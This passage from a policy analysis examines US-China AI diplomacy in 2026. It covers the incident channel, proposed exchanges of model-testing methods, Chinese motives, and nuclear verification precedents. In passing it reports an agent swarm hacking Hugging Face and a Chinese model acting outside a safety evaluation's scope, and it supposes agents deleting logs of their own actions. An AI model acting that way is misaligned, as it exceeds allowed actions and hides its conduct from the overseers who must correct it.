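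Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had not settled the dates. On 7 September, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the talks would take place mid-month. Mao Ning, a spokesperson, replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

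The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of an eighth round of trade negotiations. China Daily named three participants, all economic officials: Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Its report had only one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

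Bessent also told reporters that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. He said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The Chinese accounts of the New York talks did not mention the proposal.

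### Two texts from the Washington summit

Within a week, Beijing had accepted the idea. After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own list of results, the American one as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages of both lists. The passages are nearly identical, and neither mentions testing. In both, the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to create a communication channel for incidents.

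The American and Chinese accounts differ in two ways. The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use that term, as Berkowitz reported, but the Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue. This difference is cosmetic. The White House also said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", whereas the Chinese text has "in November 2026". The White House wording gives Washington slightly more room to argue that some other contact, such as a conversation between the leaders, met the deadline.

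The same dialogue was therefore news three times, in May, on 20 September and on 26 September, but a forecaster should count it once.

Chinese officials were guarded about what would come next. On 28 September the Foreign Ministry said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue, and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to "the responsible department", without naming it.

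### How an incident channel differs from shared testing

Evaluators test a model to find dangers before they cause harm, whereas officials would use an incident channel after something had gone wrong. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If a similar swarm broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would urgently want to know whether the US government had ordered the attack. An American official could use the channel to tell them that the agents had acted without instructions and explain what their developer was doing to stop them. Good testing might have revealed beforehand that the agents could carry out such an attack and were inclined to do so.

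The channel also requires much less disclosure. A government can report that a model has escaped its developer's control without revealing what else the model can do or how anyone tested it. Sun told Lim and Kok that the two countries could set up a notification system without strategic trust, because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. They would need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures, none of which either government has published.

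Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, went further in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, saying that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. It called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and on what should happen if a country failed to report one. Such rules could become legal obligations if the two governments put them in a treaty, and they would not require shared tests.

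The commentary also suggested a link between the channel and testing. It argued that without notifications, there would be no record of past cases from which to learn how risks develop. For instance, if several reports described agents that deleted the logs of their own actions, evaluators in both countries could start testing for that behaviour.

Officials might not use the channel. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thought the two sides could easily set up an AI notification system but doubted that they would use it effectively. Harjani also pointed out that the plan did not involve companies. That is a serious gap, since a developer will often be the first to know that its model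 has misbehaved.

In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) said that the channel "will also be set up". In November, Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Neither government has announced that the channel is working. It is separate from a memorandum on crisis communication that the two countries' armed forces agreed in September to sign as soon as possible.

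### The exchange that Bessent expects

Bessent raised testing on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to the Reuters report reprinted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share practices for keeping humans in command of the technology.

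Sharing "best practices" could mean as little as each side handing over guidance it has already published, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework or the network's advice on keeping test records, which would teach the other side almost nothing. It could also go as far as American evaluators explaining which tools they give a model to draw out its full hacking ability, and how many attempts they allow. Sharing that kind of detail would reveal how well each country can measure a danger that both take seriously.

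Bessent did not say who would take part. The obvious candidates are CAISI for the United States and CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory for China, but the officials who have led the talks do not run these bodies. Bessent heads the Treasury, while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has disagreed with Bessent over how far to restrict chip sales to China, though AsiaOne reported that Bessent later played this down. On the Chinese side, the New York session took place under the trade mechanism, while CAICT answers to the industry ministry. Each government would have to bring in another department before evaluators could exchange anything of substance.

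He did not name any models either, but an exchange of practices would not require that, because evaluators can describe how they would test a model for deception without sharing one. If the two sides chose particular models and tested them together, the exchange would move from degree 4 to degree 5. If one side gave the other access to a model before release, it would reach degree 7. The phrase "before their release" describes the kind of testing the two sides would discuss and does not promise either side access to the other's unreleased models.

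There appears to be no public Chinese confirmation of the plan. The closest thing to a Chinese agenda comes from Yuyuan Tantian, which spoke to someone involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. This person said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary then listed three realistic directions:

- working out shared standards for classifying and grading AI risks
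- settling the scope and procedure for reporting incidents
- placing AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a voice for more countries

The first item on the list, grading risks, comes close to an exchange of testing methods, which the list does not include. To grade risks, the two sides would have to decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour show a serious loss of control. Evaluators need the same definitions before they can set a maximum score for a model. Work on grading could therefore lead to work on testing, even if China never endorses Bessent's wording.

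China's silence is not a refusal, since its 2025 action plan supported shared platforms for safety tests and Chinese academics have proposed similar exchanges. But a forecaster should record the planned exchange as an American expectation rather than an agreement between the two governments.

### Was there a November session?

Bessent said in the same speech that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. The official Chinese accounts contain little sign that it did. In Xinhua's version, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's "security risks" and keep the technology under human control. Trump called for stronger cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The Xinhua text on the Chinese government's website omits Trump's remark about super intelligence. It also has "safety risks" instead of "security risks",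 probably because one Chinese word covers both meanings. Neither version mentions testing, the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

Bessent spoke mainly about military decisions. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same sentence he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". If the leaders agreed on this, they extended the 2024 nuclear principle to a much wider range of weapons, but it is impossible to tell how wide without a joint text. AsiaOne's report of his remarks does not mention an exchange of testing methods.

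There is no clear public record that the dialogue took place in November, and so no list of participants or results. The two governments may have postponed the session, treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or met without announcing it.

A quiet meeting is possible. The Foreign Ministry would not confirm the September talks two weeks before they happened, so silence beforehand is only weak evidence that no meeting is coming. Silence afterwards is stronger evidence, because Chinese state media reported the New York talks within a day, and Bessent, who had promoted the dialogue for months, would have had good reason to mention a successful session when he listed the results of the Shenzhen trip. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, an online event on 23 November, was about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel,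 which does not show whether a meeting took place.

It seems more likely that the session was postponed, or replaced by a brief discussion between the leaders, than that a separate meeting took place in secret. The American timetable had already slipped once, between May and September. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to announce a new date or report progress.

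### Trump's objection to global rules

At Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This was consistent with what his administration had told the UN Security Council in 2025. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that he had also dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race. Chinese state-backed media had called American warnings about AI a tactic to preserve the US lead.

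Xi's call for coordination sounds more favourable to an agreement, but neither published account records him asking for a treaty, a limit or a test. Beijing also objects to arrangements that Washington leads. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Foreign Ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" groups in response to an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Direct talks avoid the dispute over the UN's role, which may be one reason the two governments have made more progress in them.

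Trump's position is compatible with an exchange of testing practice, since evaluators could learn from each other while companies remained free to ignore the results. The US government's own review of new models before release is officially voluntary. His position is much harder to reconcile with a binding agreement, even one with only China, because a legal limit on what American companies may build would be regulation however many countries agreed to it. Trump might see a narrow limit differently, as he apparently did with military decisions, but the agreement on those decisions is known only from one side's spoken account.

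Other disputes could also disrupt the talks. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' warmth had not resolved their differences over AI chips and export controls. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models.

### Which degrees have the two countries reached?

Degree 4, in which officials exchange testing methods, is the only degree that has been under consideration. Only one government has announced it, and neither has reported carrying it out. Officials discussed AI at the New York session, but neither side's account suggests that anyone described a test. The incident channel does not belong on the scale, because the two governments could run it without either learning how the other evaluates a model.

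Neither government has announced anything at degrees 5 to 7. There is no plan for a joint test, for accepting each other's results or for opening unreleased models to foreign evaluators.

Degree 4 would be fairly easy to recognise if it happened in public. The two governments might name the institutions involved, or evaluators from both might publish a shared description of how to run a particular test. A private exchange would be harder to detect, and officials could have good reasons to keep discussions of hacking or weapons tests secret. So far, the dialogue has produced one confirmed session, led by economic officials, and a plan for a channel.

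## Do observers read China's engagement as a sign that it would accept binding limits?

Beijing has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel but has not confirmed an exchange of testing methods. Analysts disagree about its motives. Some think that people who advise the Chinese state are increasingly worried about advanced AI and may win officials over, in which case binding limits should become more likely over time. Others think Beijing uses safety talks mainly to get access to American technology, which would mean the talks could go on for years without producing limits. Many Chinese experts say that China will cooperate, but only on equal terms. If so, the outcome depends on Washington as much as on Beijing.

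### Growing concern among the state's advisers

Singer, Elmgren and Guest, who wrote the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, made a cautiously hopeful case in a 2025 article for AI Frontiers. Their best evidence is a change in what Chinese evaluators test. Chinese institutions had previously done little work on deception by AI systems or on AI's role in spreading weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests covered both, using Inspect, a software tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. The tests are harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a summit speech, because they required technical work.

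The three analysts also named several obstacles. In 2024 the Communist Party's leaders had called for an "AI safety supervision system", and many observers expected a body that would test models at home. Instead, China got CnAISDA, which mostly deals with foreigners. The analysts also thought the American blacklisting of BAAI would probably discourage technical exchanges. Above all, they judged that frontier safety came second to economic growth in Chinese policy. They said the "truest test" of CnAISDA's influence is whether it can help move the whole Chinese system from talking about frontier risks to reducing them.

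China shows newer signs of concern about AI safety. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia AI figures showing that Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's most respected foreign policy think tanks, warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. AI Safety in China notes that the essay drew on the International AI Safety Report. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, China has also had its own scare, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the intended scope of a safety evaluation.

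The best reply to this case is *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) by Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Lee argues that Americans mistake a Chinese debate about control for one about safety. In Lee's account, Americans argue over how fast models should advance relative to people's ability to secure them, while Chinese officials worry more that AI will weaken the party's hold on information and social order. The officials also want businesses to adopt AI quickly.

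Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and trigger unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and more home-grown technology, but not slower development.

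Lee also thinks the people most worried about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. In Lee's rough account, the state security ministry and the internet regulator favour control, while the NDRC and the industry ministry favour speed. If that is right, CnAISDA's known supporter in government and CAICT's parent ministry both favour speed. They may still want testing, since companies and officials adopt a technology more readily when they trust it, but they would have little reason to want a treaty that slows development.

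Chinese companies' behaviour supports Lee's view. Over the past year, only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release, according to Concordia AI figures cited in Thorbecke. If the government shared its advisers' concern, it could order the other five to do the same.

The advisers are also divided. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Gao also opposed restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Concern in China is real and has probably grown, but it is a better reason to expect more domestic testing than to expect Beijing to accept a legal limit.

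### Talks as a tactic

Before the May 2026 summit, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, led policy on AI and China at the White House under Biden and previously worked on arms control with Russia. He thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and sees safety talks as a way to obtain technology.

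He thinks no effective agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He would therefore limit the dialogue to safety while tightening export controls. He puts China about eight months behind and thinks tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then have a reason to negotiate, he argues, because it would feel threatened by American AI and would gain from even modest limits on it.

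McGuire's most direct evidence is the Geneva meeting of May 2024. He says the Americans sent technical experts who described the risks both countries shared, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. His former job makes him well informed, but this is one side's account of one meeting. Chinese officials who sincerely wanted equal limits would also object to rules that kept their companies behind.

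McGuire calls the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons a sensible step but doubts that more such steps will follow, because he thinks neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is accurate, Trump and Xi have since agreed on a broader principle about military decisions. That would count somewhat against McGuire's prediction, although each side gives up very little by agreeing to a principle it can interpret for itself.

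McGuire's other main evidence is China's attitude to arms control. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of that crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline and ban most nuclear tests.

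The strategists' views are good evidence that parts of the Chinese military would see a cap on AI as a trap, but weaker evidence of what Xi would decide. The strategists object to treaties that preserve a rival's advantage, and it is unclear how they would view one that did not. McGuire also says that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but he does not name one that it broke.

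His argument about verification is also incomplete. He writes that nobody could verify an agreement reached today, yet he expects a weaker China to comply because it would fear getting caught. He assumes that superior American models would detect violations but doesn't explain how.

The best answer to McGuire is that an agreement does not require good faith. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Thorbecke quotes, argues that self-interest will drive each side's decisions on safety. McGuire himself says that both countries want to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The two governments could therefore agree on a limit for selfish reasons, if each could check that the other was complying.

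Americans can use the talks tactically too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value them partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Both sides may have tactical motives for talking whether or not an agreement is coming, so such motives are weak evidence against an eventual agreement.

### Cooperation on equal terms

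Cai Cuihong of Fudan University rejected assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone, but according to a summary by AI Safety in China, she favours a mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods. The exchange would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. She also wants developing countries to have a part in AI governance.

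Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University prefers an even narrower approach. She calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and proposes work on shared risks instead. She suggests technical exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises that simulate an AI emergency, and discussions of what each side means by its terms. These ideas would take the two countries to degree 4 on the scale of engagement, but none would limit what a company may build.

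Xi and state media have made similar points more bluntly. In July 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept", as Thorbecke reports. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

On 30 August, China said that before any "substantive" talks, Washington had to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). China also wanted all participants to decide together which security threats were genuine and which were merely technological competition.

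Officials from the two countries discussed AI in New York three weeks later, with no public sign that Washington had met the condition. The post may have overstated Beijing's position, or Chinese officials may not have considered the session substantive. A longer Yuyuan Tantian commentary, 央视新闻's *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), gives some support to the second possibility. In it, someone close to the Chinese negotiators says the two countries mainly explained their attitudes and concerns.

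The commentary also argues that standards drawn up under American leadership without China would not win broad acceptance. It adds that Americans understand a major risk as a catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese side understands it as concrete harms when people use AI. Officials could therefore sign the same text and disagree about which models it covers.

A government can use a demand for equal terms to reject almost any limit. Beijing could call a limit unequal because Americans proposed it, because it relies on American tests, or because chip controls remain in place. Neither Cai nor Xiao has named a limit that China would accept if the United States did the same, and no Chinese official appears to have done so in public. Cai also warns against using AI security as an excuse to treat open-source models as a security matter. If Beijing held strictly to that position, any limit could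 exempt many of China's best models.

Even so, every party to a treaty wants equal terms, and in this case equal terms could suit China. If both countries agreed never to train a model more than slightly better than today's best, American companies would reach the cap first and Chinese companies could then catch up. Beijing would therefore have a selfish reason to accept the limit, and Washington would have one to refuse it. Zhou Bo, a colleague of Xiao's, said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that he does want the two countries to develop common rules if they can.

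### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Amodei said the plan would need China's cooperation. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

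Beijing first responded two days later, when Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, condemned fearmongering and "vicious competition" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). He was answering a reporter who had mentioned Amodei's view that China's progress in AI threatened US national security, so he may have been responding to that view as much as to the call for a slowdown.

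The next day another reporter asked him to elaborate, and he was more measured. He said that the faster AI advances, the sooner people must improve the safeguards against losing control of it, and that individual countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone. He also repeated China's support for the UN. 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) prints the full exchange, in which he neither accepts nor explicitly rejects a slower pace.

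State media were harsher. ABC News quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yuyuan Tantian argued that the American executives only wanted to slow down those catching up with them (第一财经's *3年13次修改用户隐私协议 Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026)). Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) cites Chinese experts who said that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China.

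Some outside analysts also thought the American lead was the problem. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

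Most of the stated objections, then, were to a limit that would lock in the American lead. Amodei had tied the slowdown to chip controls, so Beijing's reaction doesn't show how it would respond to a slowdown without them. Beijing also never had to accept or reject the proposal, because it came from company executives and Trump had rejected it before the Foreign Ministry spoke.

Some signs suggest a broader reluctance. No Chinese official publicly offered to slow down in return for access to chips, which would have been an easy way to show interest. According to Channing Lee, Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, although China's agreement is only Trump's claim. Gao's remarks in December would also apply to a slowdown that treated both countries equally.

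But Gao thinks regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, which could include keeping a model off the market if it fails a test for weapons knowledge. The episode is strong evidence that China would refuse a limit designed to keep it behind, weaker evidence that it would refuse a slowdown on equal terms, and almost no evidence about whether it would accept a ban on particular dangerous abilities.

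### What would tell the explanations apart?

All three explanations could be true of different parts of the Chinese state. A scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory may fear loss of control while a trade negotiator wants chips and a diplomat wants equal status. Some future events would still show which motive was guiding policy.

| Explanations to separate | What to watch | What each would predict |
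|---|---|---|
| Concern and tactics | Whether China forces its own companies to test for severe dangers and delays models that fail | Concern: it does so even if it gains nothing abroad. Tactics: it issues only guidance and promises |
| Tactics and equal terms | Whether China offers its unreleased models for testing or only asks to see American ones | Tactics: it asks without offering. Equal terms: it offers if the United States does |
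| Concern and equal terms | Whether China reports a dangerous incident at a Chinese company after Washington has failed to report one of its own | Concern: it reports anyway. Equal terms: it waits for Washington |

Compulsory testing would be the easiest of these to observe, because developers would have to know the rules. The tests would need to cover dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, because China already regulates political content closely and more rules of that kind would support Channing Lee's argument about control. Even tests for those dangers would not show that Beijing was willing to let foreigners check the results.

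China seems unlikely to offer its unreleased models for testing for now. In mid-2026 Chinese officials discussed with leading technology companies whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such restrictions might still allow an exception for official evaluators. Beijing might also make an offer only because it expected Washington to refuse, so an offer that named a model, a testing team and a date would be more convincing than a general one. If Washington never offers an American model, Beijing's failure to offer a Chinese one would be as consistent with a demand for equal terms as with tactical engagement.

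McGuire expects pressure to make Beijing more willing to negotiate. That theory would look stronger if Beijing became more willing to discuss limits after chip controls tightened. A Chinese walkout from the dialogue would not be informative, since Beijing could have left because it found the terms unequal or because it no longer hoped to get chips from the talks.

Incident reports may be the hardest to observe, because the two governments would probably keep them secret. If the governments published their rules on which incidents to report, outsiders could at least tell whether China should have reported an incident that became public.

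## Did technical cooperation lead to treaties in earlier cases?

In five well-known cases since 1958, experts from rival states worked together on ways to measure or check weapons activity. Two were followed by a treaty that came into force and bound both sides. One led to a treaty that many countries have signed but that is still not in force, and two produced no treaty. The cases give some support to the idea that shared measurement helps governments finish an agreement, but much less to the idea that it predicts one.

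### The Geneva experts and the partial test ban

In July 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. Their governments had sent them, so the meeting was at roughly degree 4 on the scale of engagement, where officials exchange testing methods. After seven weeks they agreed on a design for a worldwide detection network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. Treaty talks opened that October.

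The technical agreement did not last long. In January 1959 the United States presented new data suggesting that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The two sides then argued for years about inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow three.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over inspections by leaving underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty, signed in August 1963 and in force that October, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with its own equipment. The three countries never built the monitoring network that experts had designed in 1958.

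The treaty came five years after the conference, but by then the Cuban Missile Crisis had occurred and public alarm about radioactive fallout had grown. The experts probably helped by showing which tests were easy to detect, but their work did not produce agreement on the rest.

### Twenty years of seismology

In 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, where government seismologists from both blocs designed a system for sharing data on earthquakes and explosions. They held worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 and began a third in 1995. The trials came close to degree 5 because many countries recorded the same events and compared results.

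The group could not negotiate, and for most of its existence there was no treaty for it to support. That changed when governments stopped nuclear testing. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991, and France joined in April 1992. In September 1992 the US Congress paused American testing and set a date to end it altogether. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994 and finished in August 1996.

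The group's third trial then became the basis for the treaty's monitoring network. Without that work, the negotiators might well have needed more than two and a half years, but the seismologists had been ready long before the politicians were.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. It can take effect only after all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear capabilities have ratified it. Eight of them never have, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

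### Instruments at each other's test sites

Soviet and American scientists came closest to joint testing in a dispute over an older agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, and no joint measurements preceded it. The treaty limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed a limit of 100 kilotons in Moscow, and that his secretary of state raised it after learning overnight that the Pentagon insisted on 150.

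Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the Senate did not approve the treaty for 16 years. The public argument was about how to measure explosions. Seismologists estimate the power of a distant explosion from the size of the waves it sends through the ground, using a formula based on past explosions of known size. The American formula came mostly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves, so it overestimated explosions in places with cooler rock. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

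The same error affected estimates of Soviet tests. In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. From 1981 until 1990, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Working inside the Soviet Union could reduce the uncertainty. Scientists could use explosions of known size to calibrate the formula for Soviet rock. Nearby stations would also record several kinds of wave, each giving a separate estimate. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, their combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of e^(ln K/√Z). For example, three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 give a combined estimate accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

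In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The agreement gave a private group access that American officials had lacked. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions there to test the stations' performance. Members of Congress proposed a government network of 12 stations in the Soviet Union, but the White House rejected the plan.

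In 1988 the governments held their own Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This is the nearest precedent for degree 7, where one country's evaluators examine the other's unreleased AI models. The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions with a cable buried beside the bomb, where the expanding shock wave would crush it. At the Nevada explosion, the cables gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently over the legal limit. Soviet scientists used seismic measurements, which American officials had called unreliable, and got 140 kilotons, the planned size.

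The treaty entered into force in December 1990, four years after the first stations opened and two years after the joint experiment. In a Russian account of the NRDC project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the scientists restarted stalled negotiations and achieved something politicians could not.

Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical, arguing that the real obstacle was American reluctance to limit testing and that officials exaggerated the technical doubts. The cable method could not detect secret tests, because someone had to install the cable in advance. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage, since time spent on the method would delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the NRDC, so the article is hardly neutral, but the official's admission supports its argument.

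Joint measurement probably made ratification easier because it helped both governments answer the charge that nobody could check the limit. Relations were also improving fast. In 1987 the two countries had signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and allowed inspections on each other's territory. By the time they measured each other's explosions, they had already accepted the 150-kiloton limit and the principle of inspection.

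### Biological weapons: a draft treaty and a sudden end

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In September 1991 its members asked government experts to study possible checks. The United States had been blocking negotiations on verification and accepted the study as a compromise. In its *Report* (1993), the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts identified 21 measures after four sessions in Geneva. Supporters of verification found the results encouraging, while critics found them vague.

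President Bill Clinton's administration was more willing to negotiate, and talks on a binding protocol began in 1995. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that more than 50 states regularly took part. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a complete draft.

The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The United States argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The last negotiating session failed three weeks later. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the members suspended their conference, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

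Governments knew that the United States disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiation (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*). A forecaster who had counted the experts' report, six years of talks and a full draft as signs of progress would have been very confident of an agreement in early 2001, but the change of American president that January mattered more.

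### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

The closest precedent between the United States and China began with visits by nuclear scientists. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site in 1982, and a group of five from Los Alamos followed in 1990. Three of the five had links to American intelligence. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depth later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese explosions.

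*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a formal exchange that followed a July 1994 request from the State Department. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos at the time and championed the exchange. In October 1994, he took four colleagues to China's main weapons laboratory. He learned much later that, during the week of their visit, their hosts' organisation had tested a nuclear device designed to help China build more advanced warheads.

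Hecker wanted broad scientific contact, but the US government restricted the work mainly to arms control and the protection of nuclear materials. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine technologies for guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. This was practical work in China, but it belongs at degree 4 because it did not measure anything that a treaty might limit.

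The exchange ended the next year. A congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs, and press coverage focused on the laboratories. Beijing denied any theft, according to the Arms Control Association. A US government panel then found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended a separate study of the scientific contacts because of their possible value for safety and nonproliferation.

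There is little evidence that secrets leaked through the exchange itself, but this made little political difference. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defence of the programme, says it had elaborate controls from the start and was only beginning to produce benefits when it stopped.

Attempts to revive the exchange failed over the wording of a letter. The Chinese general in charge wanted Washington to state in writing that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial", but Hecker reports that officials in George W. Bush's administration would agree to "legal" and not to "beneficial". Civilian cooperation continued and improved security at Chinese nuclear sites. From 2004, Hecker also took part in semi-official workshops where specialists from both countries compared assessments of North Korea's programme. None of this led to an arms control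 treaty between China and the United States.

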